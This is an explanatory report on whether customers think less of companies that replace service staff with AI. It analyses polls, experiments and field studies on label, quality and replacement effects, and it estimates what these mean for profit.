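# Do customers think less of companies that replace staff with AI?

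## What exactly is the claim, and how can it be tested?

Companies have long used machines such as telephone menus and self-service tills for parts of customer service, which includes answering questions, taking orders and fixing problems. Large language models have let them automate much more of it. Many people believe that customers think less of a company, and perhaps buy less from it, once artificial intelligence (AI) does work that its staff used to do. The customer penalty is any such drop in customers' ratings or purchases.

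If customers penalise companies for replacing staff with AI, this could hurt profit as well as reputation. The simplest estimate of the gain from automating is the wages saved minus the price of the software. That overstates the gain if customers buy less, because it leaves out the profit on lost sales. Suppose a retailer has sales of $100 million and keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying for its goods. It cuts service wages by $3 million a year and spends $1 million on AI, so it seems to be $2 million better off. A 2% fall in sales would reduce that gain by $600,000, and a 6.7% fall would wipe it out.

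The software bill and the wage saving are uncertain too. In March, the research and advisory company Gartner (2026) forecast that more than half of customer service organisations will double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff. It also warned that rapid cuts can lead to worse service and expensive reversals. Some companies have already reversed cuts, and so pay again for recruitment and training. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, in a newer Gartner survey of 275 service leaders, 7% had rehired people after earlier cuts and 11% planned to do so within 18 months.

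### What service bots do, and who uses them

A service bot is software or a robot that deals with customers directly, such as a chatbot, a voice agent on the phone or a robot waiter. Older chatbots mostly looked up answers. Customers now expect to book appointments, place orders and manage subscriptions through chatbots, according to Gartner's (2026) February and March survey of 3,566 customers. Of those who use generative AI, 58% said it had completed a task for them. Some of them probably used general tools such as ChatGPT. Customers were about three times as likely to have used these tools in their latest service problem as a company's own chatbot. Companies also let bots settle disputes, according to *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026).

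How well the bots do this depends a good deal on whether customers type or speak. In *$\tau$-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave them 278 tasks of the kind that shops, airlines and phone companies handle, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. A simulated customer made each request, and the researchers checked whether the company's database ended up correct. OpenAI's GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. Voice bots from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and varied accents. Accents alone lowered the xAI bot's score by 38% relative to clear audio but barely affected the Google bot's, so two customers of one company can get quite different service from the same bot. The voice models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and the text model is older. Models have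 improved quickly since, so these scores are best read as a record of early 2026.

Customer service bots tend to fail by giving wrong information, breaking company policy, leaving transactions unfinished or misunderstanding what the customer wants. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists all four. Staff make these mistakes too, so a bot's failure rate only shows that it serves customers worse if someone has measured the staff on the same work.

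Estimates of how many companies use AI in customer service vary widely, mostly because people disagree about what counts. Roland Berger surveyed more than 550 service decision-makers between November 2025 and March 2026 for *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), and 54% reported using it, down from 95% a year earlier. The consultancy attributes the fall mainly to a narrower definition of AI, though companies had also dropped some pilots. Gartner's figure from autumn 2025, which Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs* repeats, was 74% with at least one use.

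Much of this is augmentation, meaning AI that helps staff instead of replacing them. Within Roland Berger's 54%, 44% had tools that support human agents, 39% had conversational self-service, and only 17% had systems that handle a request from start to finish. The same company may well do both. L'Oréal does, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). An adviser who wanted to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and now types a prompt, while shoppers at two of its brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, use AI tools to track orders and get answers. A customer on the phone to that adviser may never know AI was involved.

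Fully fledged AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, are rarer. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 9% of respondents to a McKinsey survey of May and June 2026 said their organisations were using them at scale in service operations. Surveys like these also lean towards large companies (Roland Berger's took none with fewer than 250 staff). Official statistics, which cover small firms too, give lower figures for overall AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, puts the share of American firms using AI in any business function at 18% around the turn of the year. Two thirds of the users used it only to augment tasks, and 2% of firms reported AI-related job losses. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more staff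 used AI, mostly with no change in headcount so far.

The rate of actual replacement in customer service falls between what the headlines suggest and those national averages. In the survey that Gibson reports, 21% of service leaders said their organisation had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. Gartner (2025) had found 20% a year earlier, but with samples of about 300, a one-point difference is too small to show a change. More cuts may follow, as respondents to the McKinsey survey named service operations and supply chains as the functions most likely to lose staff in the next year, according to Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) in *The state of AI in 2026*. But a similar forecast proved too high. In the previous year's survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's total workforce, while 14% of this year's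 respondents reported that it had.

### Three parts of the penalty

A company's use of AI may annoy a customer for any of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

- The quality gap (Q) is the part of the penalty that arises because the bot serves people worse than staff did. A better bot would remove it.
- The label effect (L) arises only because customers believe a machine served them, with the service itself unchanged. A better bot would not necessarily help.
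- The replacement effect (R) arises because customers know that people lost their jobs to the machine. Keeping those people on in other work might remove it, even if the bot stayed exactly as it was.

The total penalty is therefore Q + L + R. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers show four groups of customers a different version of a service each and ask them to rate it out of 7.

| What customers get and believe | Rating | Drop from the row above |
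|---|---|---|
| Normal service from a person | 5.8 | |
| Worse service, which they believe came from a person | 5.4 | Q = 0.4 |
| The same worse service, which they know came from a bot | 4.9 | L = 0.5 |
| As above, and they know the company dismissed staff | 4.5 | R = 0.4 |

The total penalty, from the first row to the last, is 1.3 points. Someone who compared only those two rows could attribute it to any of the three causes.

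A part can also be negative. Managers in Roland Berger's survey reported that AI had improved response times by 19% on average and made customers more willing to recommend the company. These results are self-reported, and Roland Berger sells such projects, but where the managers are right, the quality gap favours the bot. With L and R as in the table, the bot's better service would have to add 0.9 points to cancel the penalty.

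How the total drop divides between Q and L depends on the order in which the changes are introduced. A fifth group might get service as good as a person's, know it came from a bot, and rate it 5.6 (also invented). Starting from 5.8, the label then lowers the rating by only 0.2, and worse service lowers it by another 0.7, to 4.9. The total is still 0.9, but Q is now 0.7 instead of 0.4, and L is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Neither split is wrong. In this made-up case, customers mind a bot mainly when its service is worse, and no single figure for the label effect can express that. A study that tests all eight combinations of the three changes can show this dependence directly. It can also average over the possible orders, which here gives 0.55 for Q and 0.35 for L.

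There is reason to expect such interactions in practice, though the AI label may soften the effect of poor service in one setting and sharpen it in another. *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* (Garvey and Cian, 2024) reviews marketing research on how people respond to a machine's mistakes. In one study, by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, participants read a real tweet about Fiat Chrysler's recall of 4.8 million vehicles. They judged the brand less harshly when they learned that an AI, rather than a person, had made the error. But people punish bad advice more severely when it comes from an AI, unless they think the AI can learn.

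L and R are also hard to separate because a customer who recognises a bot may guess that it has taken somebody's job, even without news of dismissals. The bot alone can also prompt the cost-cutting inference, the belief that the company automated to save money at the customer's expense, though a report of layoffs may well strengthen it. In an experiment that only reveals the bot, both reactions will be counted under L. Some of what looks like dislike of machines could therefore be dislike of the company's presumed motives.

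R also requires customers to know or suspect that a company has replaced staff, and most companies shrink their service teams quietly. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 63% of service leaders were reducing frontline staff through attrition, meaning they did not replace people who left, while 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI by early 2027. Few customers will hear about unfilled posts, but some companies announce their cuts publicly. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that the software company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 and credited AI agents with handling millions of conversations, CX Dive reported.

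### Four kinds of evidence

Polls are the cheapest way to look for a penalty, but the worst at separating its causes. They can represent a whole population, but we don't know which bot each respondent has in mind. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, a company that sells service bots. More than half said they had actively tried to get round a chatbot, which suggests a label effect. But the most common complaint, from 25.9%, was that a bot had failed to understand them, and about 85% said they were very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Those answers point towards the quality gap. However, the 85% were guessing how they would react to a bot that most of them had perhaps never used, and the poll cannot measure how much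 either effect contributes.

In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a described situation and ask how they would react. The Fiat Chrysler study worked this way. Because assignment is random, a difference in the answers must come from the difference in the text or from luck, which a large sample reduces. Researchers can vary whether the service is good or bad, whether a person or a bot provides it, and whether staff were dismissed, so this method can separate all three parts and is the easiest way to measure R. However, vignettes are artificial. Every reader is told about the dismissals, which many real customers would never have noticed, and participants only read about the bot instead of having to deal with it.

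An experiment with a real service encounter removes part of that problem, because participants chat with a bot or a person, or a robot brings them something. Researchers can isolate L by holding the service constant and changing only what people believe about who provides it. Studies that do this are the most direct test of whether customers object to machines as such. Researchers can isolate Q by varying the service and holding the belief constant. For R, they still have to tell participants a story about the company's staff, so that part of the study is a vignette again. Participants also know they are in a study, and often have no money of their own at stake.

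A field experiment randomly assigns real customers to different treatments and records what they do. Luo and colleagues did this in 2019 with a sales chatbot. Garvey and Cian report that customers who could assume the bot was human bought significantly more often than those who learned it was a bot. Both groups dealt with the same bot, so the difference is a label effect in actual sales. Field experiments can also measure Q if a company sends some customers to staff and others to a bot. R is much harder to measure because a company cannot dismiss its staff for half of its customers and keep them for the rest, although a researcher could tell only some customers about real dismissals. Otherwise, the remaining option is to compare a company's sales or brand ratings before and after it cuts jobs, ideally against similar companies that did not. At best, that comparison captures the total penalty,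 along with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

Studies also differ in what they measure. Satisfaction is a rating of the encounter, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Brand attitude is a judgement of the company, so a replacement effect may show up there even when the encounter went well. Studies can also record whether people intend to buy and whether they actually do. A single study can cover several of these measures. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek had an AI representative of the ride-hailing company Uber present an unexpectedly high price, and asked about satisfaction, purchase and willingness to deal with the company again.

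A change in one outcome doesn't produce a fixed change in another. A half-point drop in satisfaction may cost a company nothing if its customers are tied to a contract or every rival uses the same bot, but it may cost a great deal if customers can switch easily. People also announce boycotts more readily than they carry them out. Only the last of the four outcomes, actual purchases, enters directly into the calculation for the invented retailer with its $2 million saving.

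## What do customers say in surveys?

In December 2023, Gartner asked 5,728 customers about AI in customer service. Gartner (2024) reported that 64% would prefer companies not to use it, and that 53% would consider switching to a rival if they learned that a company planned to introduce it. Customers' main worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. AI displacing jobs came second, ahead of wrong answers.

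The first worry is mostly about the quality gap, because a bot that can't help and doesn't transfer customers to someone who can is worse service. The second worry could produce a replacement effect. But a ranking of worries doesn't show how many of the 64% would drop their objection if the bot worked well or if nobody lost a job to it, or how strongly they felt. Some may have preferred a company without AI about as strongly as they prefer one with shorter queues.

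### Has opinion softened since 2023?

Customers seemed more favorable to AI in Gartner's early 2026 survey. Half said their interactions are easier when companies use generative AI, but 87% called it essential that those companies also offer a way to reach a human agent. Gartner also asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, and the most common answer was being able to switch to a person.

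Gartner's first question was about what customers would prefer and its second was about what they find easier, so the results don't show that customers went from 64% against AI to 50% in favour within a little over two years. Someone who would rather wait two minutes for a chatbot than 20 for a person can truthfully say that AI makes contact easier and still wish that the company had hired more people.

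The meaning of "AI" had also changed between the two surveys. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT was a year old, and the AI most customers had used in customer service was probably an older chatbot. The 2026 question was about generative AI, which many respondents knew from tools they had chosen themselves. Gartner (2026) reported in July that customers' use of outside tools such as ChatGPT for service problems had nearly doubled in a year, while their use of companies' own chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022. The newer sample also includes both consumers and people who buy for businesses. Still, customers in both surveys wanted to be able to reach a person.

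Surveys that repeat a question can show whether opinion is changing, and two of them found small shifts in opposite directions. Hospitality Net's *Ten AI Customer Service Statistics for 2026* describes an annual survey in which 49% of American customers said they were more comfortable using AI for support than the year before, up two points. In AnswerConnect (2026), the share of people in the US, UK and Canada who would rather speak to a real person than to AI rose from 83% in October 2025 to 85% in April 2026. Neither change suggests that opinion has moved much.

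### What happens when the problem gets solved

Gladly's *2026 Customer Expectations Report* (2026) reports that AI solved the problem for 88% of customers, but only 22% said the experience made them prefer the company. Gladly, a customer service software company, surveyed 1,000 American consumers with Wakefield Research and published the report in January 2026. Several outlets repeated the two figures that year.

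The 88% covers problems solved "through AI or a hybrid AI-to-human interaction", according to Business Journal Daily's *AI resolves issues but quietly breaks loyalty*, though Gladly's own download page shortens this to issues resolved by AI. The figure therefore includes an unknown number of customers whom a bot passed to a member of staff, who then fixed the problem. EMARKETER's *AI customer service resolves issues but fails to build brand loyalty* gives the 88% as a share of those who use AI-powered support, so it also leaves out people who avoid bots altogether.

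Customers seem to succeed much less often when no person can step in. ITPro's *Your customers aren’t keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced* reports on a YouGov survey for the software company Pega. Half of respondents said they rarely or never got a successful outcome from AI alone, while 80% said they always or often did better with a human alone. Pega's figures describe people's usual experience and Gladly's describes whether an issue got solved, so the gap between 88% and 50% overstates how much the surveys disagree. Still, the 88% isn't the success rate of bots alone, because it includes issues that staff helped solve.

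The 22% figure does not mean that the other 78% thought less of the company. Most people whose phone company corrects a bill probably feel about the same as before, whoever corrected it. To calculate a customer penalty from the 22%, Gladly would need the same figure for customers served by staff from start to finish. If that were also 22%, the penalty on this measure would be zero.

A Sogolytics survey of 1,011 American adults suggests that many customers are indifferent. *As retailers automate CX trust deficit grows* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that 22% said AI harms the customer experience and 19% said AI improves it. About 59% therefore chose neither.

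The largest of these polls also suggests mild disappointment. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring and managing customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025. *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general. Still, about four in five saw some benefit. Overall satisfaction with companies rose by 3 points to 79%, with gains in every industry. Many things besides AI affect satisfaction, so the rise doesn't show that AI helped, but any harm AI did was too small to prevent it.

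### Questions about replaced staff

Nearly all of these questions are about companies *using* AI, which they can do without cutting jobs. To isolate the effect of replacing staff, a pollster would have to describe a company that replaced staff with AI and kept its service as good as before, then ask whether people would still buy from it. Very few polls do this. Gartner and Qualtrics both found that customers worry about job losses. In the Qualtrics survey, 47% had this worry, compared with 53% for misuse of personal data and 50% for losing contact with humans. But people can worry about jobs in general without holding it against a particular company.

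A few pollsters have come closer to the question by asking about the removal of people. AnswerConnect found that 70% think customer service would get worse if AI replaced humans, up from 65% in the autumn, but that is a prediction about quality rather than an opinion of the company. Long (2025), in *75% of consumers left frustrated by AI customer service*, reports that Glance, which sells software for guided customer support, surveyed more than 600 Americans. CXM Today's article of the same title adds that nearly 90% reported reduced loyalty when a company removes human support. Here, too, customers may mainly resent having nobody to turn to, and could give the same answer about a company that had moved its entire phone team to better jobs.

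Polls about an actual company's layoffs are rarer still. Echo Group's *AI Layoffs Public Verdict* (2026) covers Meta's decision to cut 8,000 jobs while spending heavily on AI. Of those who answered, 68% called the cuts concerning for workers and 18% called them a smart business move. Echo Group sees a real risk to Meta's reputation, but only 190 people took part, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points even if the sample was random. The two answers are also compatible, since a shareholder could consider the cuts both smart and bad for workers. And people who feel sorry for the staff may still use Instagram as much as before.

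The best evidence of what people think companies owe their workers comes from a survey of 1,000 American adults that Just Capital, a non-profit, ran with the Harris Poll in April. Its report, *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), found that 64% expect companies to give advance notice of workforce changes due to AI, and 58% think companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment on supporting displaced workers. In a parallel survey of 105 corporate leaders, only 27% said their company gives notice of layoffs. The public therefore has grounds to disapprove of many companies, if it hears about them, but these surveys don't show whether people would buy less as a result.

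The same survey suggests that many people would readily suspect a company of introducing a chatbot to save money. While 72% said AI benefits shareholders, only 32% said it benefits workers. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a survey of 2,000 British people, 65% expected the economic gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. In the first of these two surveys, 57% put lower prices for customers among their top three uses for the profits from AI. Lower prices might ease the suspicion, but neither survey tested this.

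### The general climate

In the absence of direct questions, commentators often argue from what the public thinks about AI and work. EMARKETER's *AI-first strategies risk backlash amid job loss fears* warns that brands may face a backlash if consumers associate their AI with layoffs. Most Americans do expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years in June 2026, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected fewer within 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. In a spring poll of 1,099 adults that gave no time limit, YouGov (2026) found that 64% expected fewer jobs.

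General unease about AI has been high for longer. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in mid-2023, and was 52% again this June in a survey of 3,488 adults. The newest reading is no more positive; Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that an index of American sentiment on AI, based on more than 7,300 people, stood at 42 out of 100 in October.

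Two of these polls asked more directly about companies. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. YouGov asked how AI compares with people who provide customer service professionally, and 48% said it was worse, 18% better and 20% about equal. 43% thought it would still be worse in a decade. Many customers may therefore expect poor service from a bot, which could lower their ratings even if the bot does well.

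People use AI even when they dislike where it is heading, so such figures are not reliable forecasts of lost business. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) describes another Pew survey from 2026, in which only 16% thought AI would be good for society over the next 20 years. Yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier.

### How wording and sponsors shape the results

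Answers like that 16% also depend heavily on the question. Five or six weeks later, 31% of Americans told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be positive. Three weeks after that, 70% told Just Capital's pollsters that AI would be a net positive within five years. Public opinion can hardly have changed that fast. The questions covered different time horizons and left different amounts of room for a middle answer. In Pew's survey, 44% said neither positive nor negative, and a question about the *net* effect pushes such people to pick a side.

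Questions about bots and people are just as sensitive to wording. Metrigy, a research firm, asked consumers which they preferred, then asked which they would prefer if either would resolve the issue. Verint, which sells automation for customer service, asked 5,000 Americans whether they would switch to an automated service that could fully resolve their issue, according to SalesTechStar's *New Verint Survey Reveals Rising Customer Service Expectations*. Parloa's *Consumer Patience Index 2026* includes a similar question about automation that consistently solves people's problems.

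| Poll | What people were to assume | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerConnect | Nothing | 85% would rather speak to a person |
| Metrigy | Nothing | 84.9% prefer a human agent |
| Metrigy | Either would resolve the issue | 80.1% prefer a human agent |
| Verint | Nothing | 61% prefer a human agent |
| Verint | Automation could fully resolve the issue | 69% would switch to it |
| Parloa | Automation consistently solves their problems | 84.9% would keep using it |

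The same person could be counted in both Metrigy's 80.1% and Parloa's 84.9%. Metrigy asked whether people would choose a person or a bot if both worked well, while Parloa asked whether they would accept a bot that worked. Someone who would rather talk to a person may still happily settle for the bot, so Metrigy's result doesn't necessarily mean that customers object to machines that work.

Of all these polls, Metrigy's pair of questions comes closest to measuring a label effect. A promise that the problem would be solved changed the answers of only about 5 people in 100. But respondents may have doubted the promise or expected a person to be quicker or kinder, so their answers may still reflect the quality they expected.

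Parloa also asked people to choose between faster automated help "with minor accuracy trade-offs" and a longer wait for a human who would make sure their issue was resolved. Two thirds chose the human. Since only the human option promised a resolution and the automated one came with errors, the result doesn't show which option people would prefer if both were equally accurate.

AnswerConnect, which sells call answering by humans, and Parloa, which sells AI agents, both publicise customers' frustration with automated service, and each explains it in a way that suits its product. AnswerConnect blames the label effect. Its chief executive, Natalie Ruiz, said that AI "isn't failing because of the technology" but because it takes away the feeling of being understood, which customers value most. Parloa blames the quality gap, and its *1 in 3 Americans would rather switch brands* (2026) calls resistance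 to automation "fundamentally a performance problem". Much of Parloa's survey is about old-fashioned phone menus, which its AI agents are meant to replace. Parloa later used the results to argue for voice agents in *How many customers is your CX system costing you?* (2026).

None of this means that either company invented its numbers. Metrigy sells neither bots nor call handlers and got almost the same answer as AnswerConnect, and Verint reported a majority for humans although it sells automation. Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline than over the answers themselves. Parloa's respondents had all contacted a customer service department in the past year, and the polling firm did not weight their answers to match the population, so they can't be assumed to represent Americans in general. Parloa also reports one result inconsistently.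 In its index, 60.1% of people will repeat themselves only once before giving up on a bot, while in its press release the same 60.1% will do so "at most twice".

### Why "would consider switching" is not switching

Gartner's 53% is the most alarming figure for a company and the easiest to misuse. Customers can *consider* switching without any effort, and the figure applies only if they find out about the AI. To leave, they must then care enough to look for a rival, find one they like as much, and go through the trouble of moving. That rival may use AI too. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five of the 53% notices the AI, a quarter of those look around, and half of those leave. The company would lose 1.3% of its customers. For the retailer with the $2 million saving, a matching fall in sales would reduce profit by about $400,000, a fifth of the saving.

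Answers about switching companies also vary with the wording of the question. Verint found that 79% of Americans would switch after one bad experience, while Sogolytics found that 33% were likely to. When Parloa asked what people had done after bad customer service, 34.9% said they had switched brands. These questions covered bad service of any kind, including from staff, so none of these figures measures a reaction to AI.

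Headlines tend to leave out any remaining caution. Parloa's "1 in 3" comes from a question about what people would do to avoid being put on hold. The exact figure was 29.9%, and the other options included waking up at 5 a.m. (21.1%) and texting an ex (12%). In Tangermann's headline about the poll, customers "are ditching" companies that make them talk to AI.

Questions about past behaviour are better, but still imperfect. The market research platform SegmentOS surveyed 1,017 American adults for *36% of Americans Have Punished a Brand for Using AI*, published in June 2026. The 36% said they had acted against a brand in the past six months because it felt too AI-driven. Those actions included cancelling and moving to a competitor, but also writing a bad review or just unsubscribing, which may cost the brand almost nothing. A brand can also feel AI-driven because of its adverts or product pictures,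 without having replaced anyone in customer service. People can also be wrong about why or when they left.

Surveys could also underestimate how many customers will leave. Some people who tell a pollster that they don't mind AI will gradually stop buying after a few bad chatbot conversations, without deciding to switch. Companies may not notice, since 30% of consumers in the Qualtrics survey tell nobody about a bad experience, while 47% of bad experiences lead people to spend less.

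## Do customers mark down a machine that serves them as well as a person?

Metrigy's respondents had to imagine a bot that would solve their problem. Researchers can measure the label effect more directly by actually serving people.

In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in person and online. Customers rated identical service lower when it came from a bot. The difference disappeared when the company shared its savings with them through a discount, and customers preferred the bot when it was clearly better than the staff.

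### Identical service from a bot and a person

Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues (2023) describe six experiments in *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate*. Some took place in coffee shops and others online, with hotel booking agents and phone companies, according to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers*. The researchers randomly assigned people to a human or a bot, then asked how satisfied they were and what they thought of the company.

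In one field experiment, a humanoid robot called Pepper took orders at a coffee shop in the Netherlands. Customers who ordered from Pepper were 8.8% less satisfied and less likely to recommend the shop than those who ordered from a person, according to *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a summary of the research in the marketing newsletter Science Says. Men were more critical of the robot than women. Pepper may have misheard people or spoken stiffly, so worse service could explain part of the 8.8% difference.

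Researchers can keep the service identical more easily online, where the customer sees only text. The researchers told some participants that their chatbot was human. Participants who thought they were talking to a bot gave lower ratings, whether or not they were right. In one online experiment, the drop was 8.46%. This is a better estimate of the label effect than the coffee shop figure, but the two are close, which suggests that any clumsiness on Pepper's part did not matter much.

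If customers served by staff gave 5.8 out of 7, as in the invented table earlier, a drop of 8.46% would bring the rating down to 5.3. The average would fall by the same half point if half of customers took off one point and the rest took off nothing. Few companies would be happy with that, but it is milder than Gartner's poll might lead you to expect.

The other two results come from changing what the customer gets. Science Says gives these figures for satisfaction and willingness to recommend the company:

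| Bot | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Robot taking coffee orders | Person taking coffee orders | 8.8% lower |
| Online service labelled as a bot's | The same service labelled as a person's | 8.46% lower |
| Bot, with a 20% discount | Person, with no discount | 0.39%, or almost none |
| Bot answering without delay | Person answering more slowly | Up to 55% higher |

In the third row, only the bot's customers got the discount. Customers served by a person might also have given higher ratings if they had paid a fifth less. The result shows that a discount can make up for the label effect, but not that customers who got it stopped minding the bot.

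A discount of that size is also expensive. If a tenth of the invented retailer's $100 million in sales went through the bot, a 20% discount on those sales would cost the whole $2 million it gains from automating, unless the lower prices attracted new business. A smaller discount might work as well, particularly if the company explained where the money came from.

The study in the fourth row tested speed as much as bots. Castelo got the idea from changing a flight through Expedia, where a human agent took several minutes to answer each question and a bot introduced later was "almost instant". A bot would have no such advantage over staff who answer at once. The researchers had also told people to expect an immediate reply, which may have drawn their attention to speed.

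People who got the clearly better service from a bot were also 75% more likely to stay with the brand, 110% more willing to join a loyalty programme and 166% more likely to sign up for a newsletter. These are relative increases, so how much they matter to a business depends on the starting rates. A 166% rise could mean that 8 people in 100 signed up instead of 3, or 80 instead of 30.

Customers may have disliked the bot as much as ever but liked its speed more than they disliked the bot. To use invented numbers, a bot that loses half a point for being a bot and gains two for being fast comes out 1.5 points ahead. Or the speed may have changed what customers thought of the company's reasons for using a bot, so that they marked it down less for being one. Comparing a fast bot with an equally fast person would help separate the two explanations, but the difference hardly matters to a company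 deciding whether to buy a better bot.

### Why customers think the company did it

Castelo and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to customers' suspicion that the company uses a bot to cut costs. Customers take this as a sign that the company cares less about them.

Customers rarely resent a supermarket for finding a cheaper way to run its warehouse, but they mind a company saving money when they believe it does so at their expense. That belief could explain both exceptions. A discount gives customers part of the saving, and a much better bot gives them better service and less reason to think the company's main motive was to cut costs.

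ERIM's *Consumer reactions to automation*, the summary of a talk at a Dutch management research institute, adds that customers who think a company has put profit before their experience also see it as less warm. They are then less satisfied, less willing to use or recommend the company, and more negative in online reviews. The argument and settings are so close to those of Castelo and colleagues that the talk may describe some of the same experiments, so it is safer not to count it as separate confirmation.

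The American Marketing Association's *The Disconnect Between Service Robots and Corporate Social Responsibility* reports that consumers commonly take service robots as a sign that a company is after profit, which clashes with the sincerity they expect from a company that advertises its good works. The clash is worse when the good works match the brand's image, as when a hotel chain helps homeless people. In an experiment by Belanche and colleagues, cited in the literature review of *Robots with Hearts* (Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi, 2025), people held the company more responsible for the service when a robot provided it, whether the service succeeded or failed. With no employee to thank or blame, customers may think more about the company and its motives.

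Researchers usually test a chain like this with mediation analysis. They measure how much the bot changes people's belief about the company's motive, then how strongly that belief is associated with lower ratings among people who had the same kind of server. Multiplying the two numbers gives the part of the effect that appears to pass through the belief. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the bot label lowers ratings by 0.5 points in total. If the bot raises agreement with "this company is cutting costs at my expense" by 1.5 points, and each extra point of agreement goes with a rating 0.2 points lower, the belief would account for 0.3 points of the drop and something else for the other 0.2.

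This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly decide who gets a bot, so the 1.5-point change in belief must be due to either the bot or chance. But the 0.2 is only a correlation, because they don't randomize what customers believe, and it could arise in other ways. A customer irritated by the conversation may give a low rating and then pick an unflattering motive when asked. Other customers may distrust companies in general and give low answers to both questions.

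A stronger test would give everyone the same bot but randomise the stated motive, telling some people that the company introduced it to reduce its wage bill and others that it wanted to offer help at night. If the cost-cutting inference causes the penalty, the second group's ratings should be higher. The discount and the faster bot are partial tests, because the researchers chose who got them and both should weaken the suspicion. But customers also want lower prices and faster service, so either could have raised ratings whatever people thought of the company's motive. The cost-cutting inference is therefore a good explanation of all three results, but not the only possible one.

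This explanation is also based on self-interest. Customers would object because they expect worse treatment themselves, rather than because staff lost their jobs.

### A sales call from a bot

The largest label effect in this literature comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly scripted call from either a person or a bot. They also varied whether and when the company revealed that the caller was a bot. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, some customers were told at the start of the conversation, some later, and some never.

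When customers weren't told they were dealing with a bot, it sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as its inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%, which left the bot selling about 20% less than the inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although customers who didn't know spoke to the same bot. Telling customers later in the call reduced the damage, and so did their previous experience with AI.

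Because of the label, many of these customers cut the conversation short, so the service they got left out some of what the other customers heard. In Castelo's online experiments, people got identical service and still marked it down.

A large effect was also more likely because these customers had not asked for a call. People may be a little polite to a person who interrupts their evening to sell them a loan, but few feel they owe that to a machine. Someone who rings an airline about a cancelled flight has a reason to stay on the line whether a person or a machine answers. The 80% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to customer service in general, or to a company's reputation, which the sales figures don't measure.

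A later experiment found a much smaller effect among people with more reason to listen. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches lorry drivers with loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of a call from a voice bot. When the bot said at the start that it was a bot, the probability of a response fell by about 11%.

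The drivers could earn money from the call, which may explain much of the difference from Luo's result. They were also suppliers to the platform, not its customers, and a response is a smaller commitment than a purchase. The two percentages therefore can't show that people became more tolerant of bots between the studies.

Xu and colleagues also tried adding interjections and filler words, such as "um" and "oh", to the bot's lines. This raised the probability of a response by over 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9% and drivers' stated intention to accept an order by 10.1%. Results still improved when the bot used these words and also said that it was a bot. So at least some of what people disliked was the bot's stilted way of talking, which a company can change without hiding that it uses a bot.

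In a set of laboratory experiments, Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play an investment game with an AI-enabled voice agent. In games of this type, a player decides how much money to entrust to a partner, who may or may not return a fair share. The researchers found no evidence that disclosing that the partner was a machine affected trust. Players in such a game have already agreed to take part, and nobody is trying to sell them anything.

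### How well the results have aged

The bots in both main studies are outdated. Luo's could handle a highly structured sales call in or before 2019, and Castelo's paper came out in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. In October 2023, Castelo's team was already advising companies to use large language models to give faster service.

Comparisons of bots and humans on speed or accuracy from before 2023 are out of date, because the results depend on the bot. In the label experiments, both groups received the same service, so the results depend on what people believe about bots and become outdated only when those beliefs change. Experience with good chatbots may be changing those beliefs, though YouGov's poll suggests that many Americans still expect worse service from AI.

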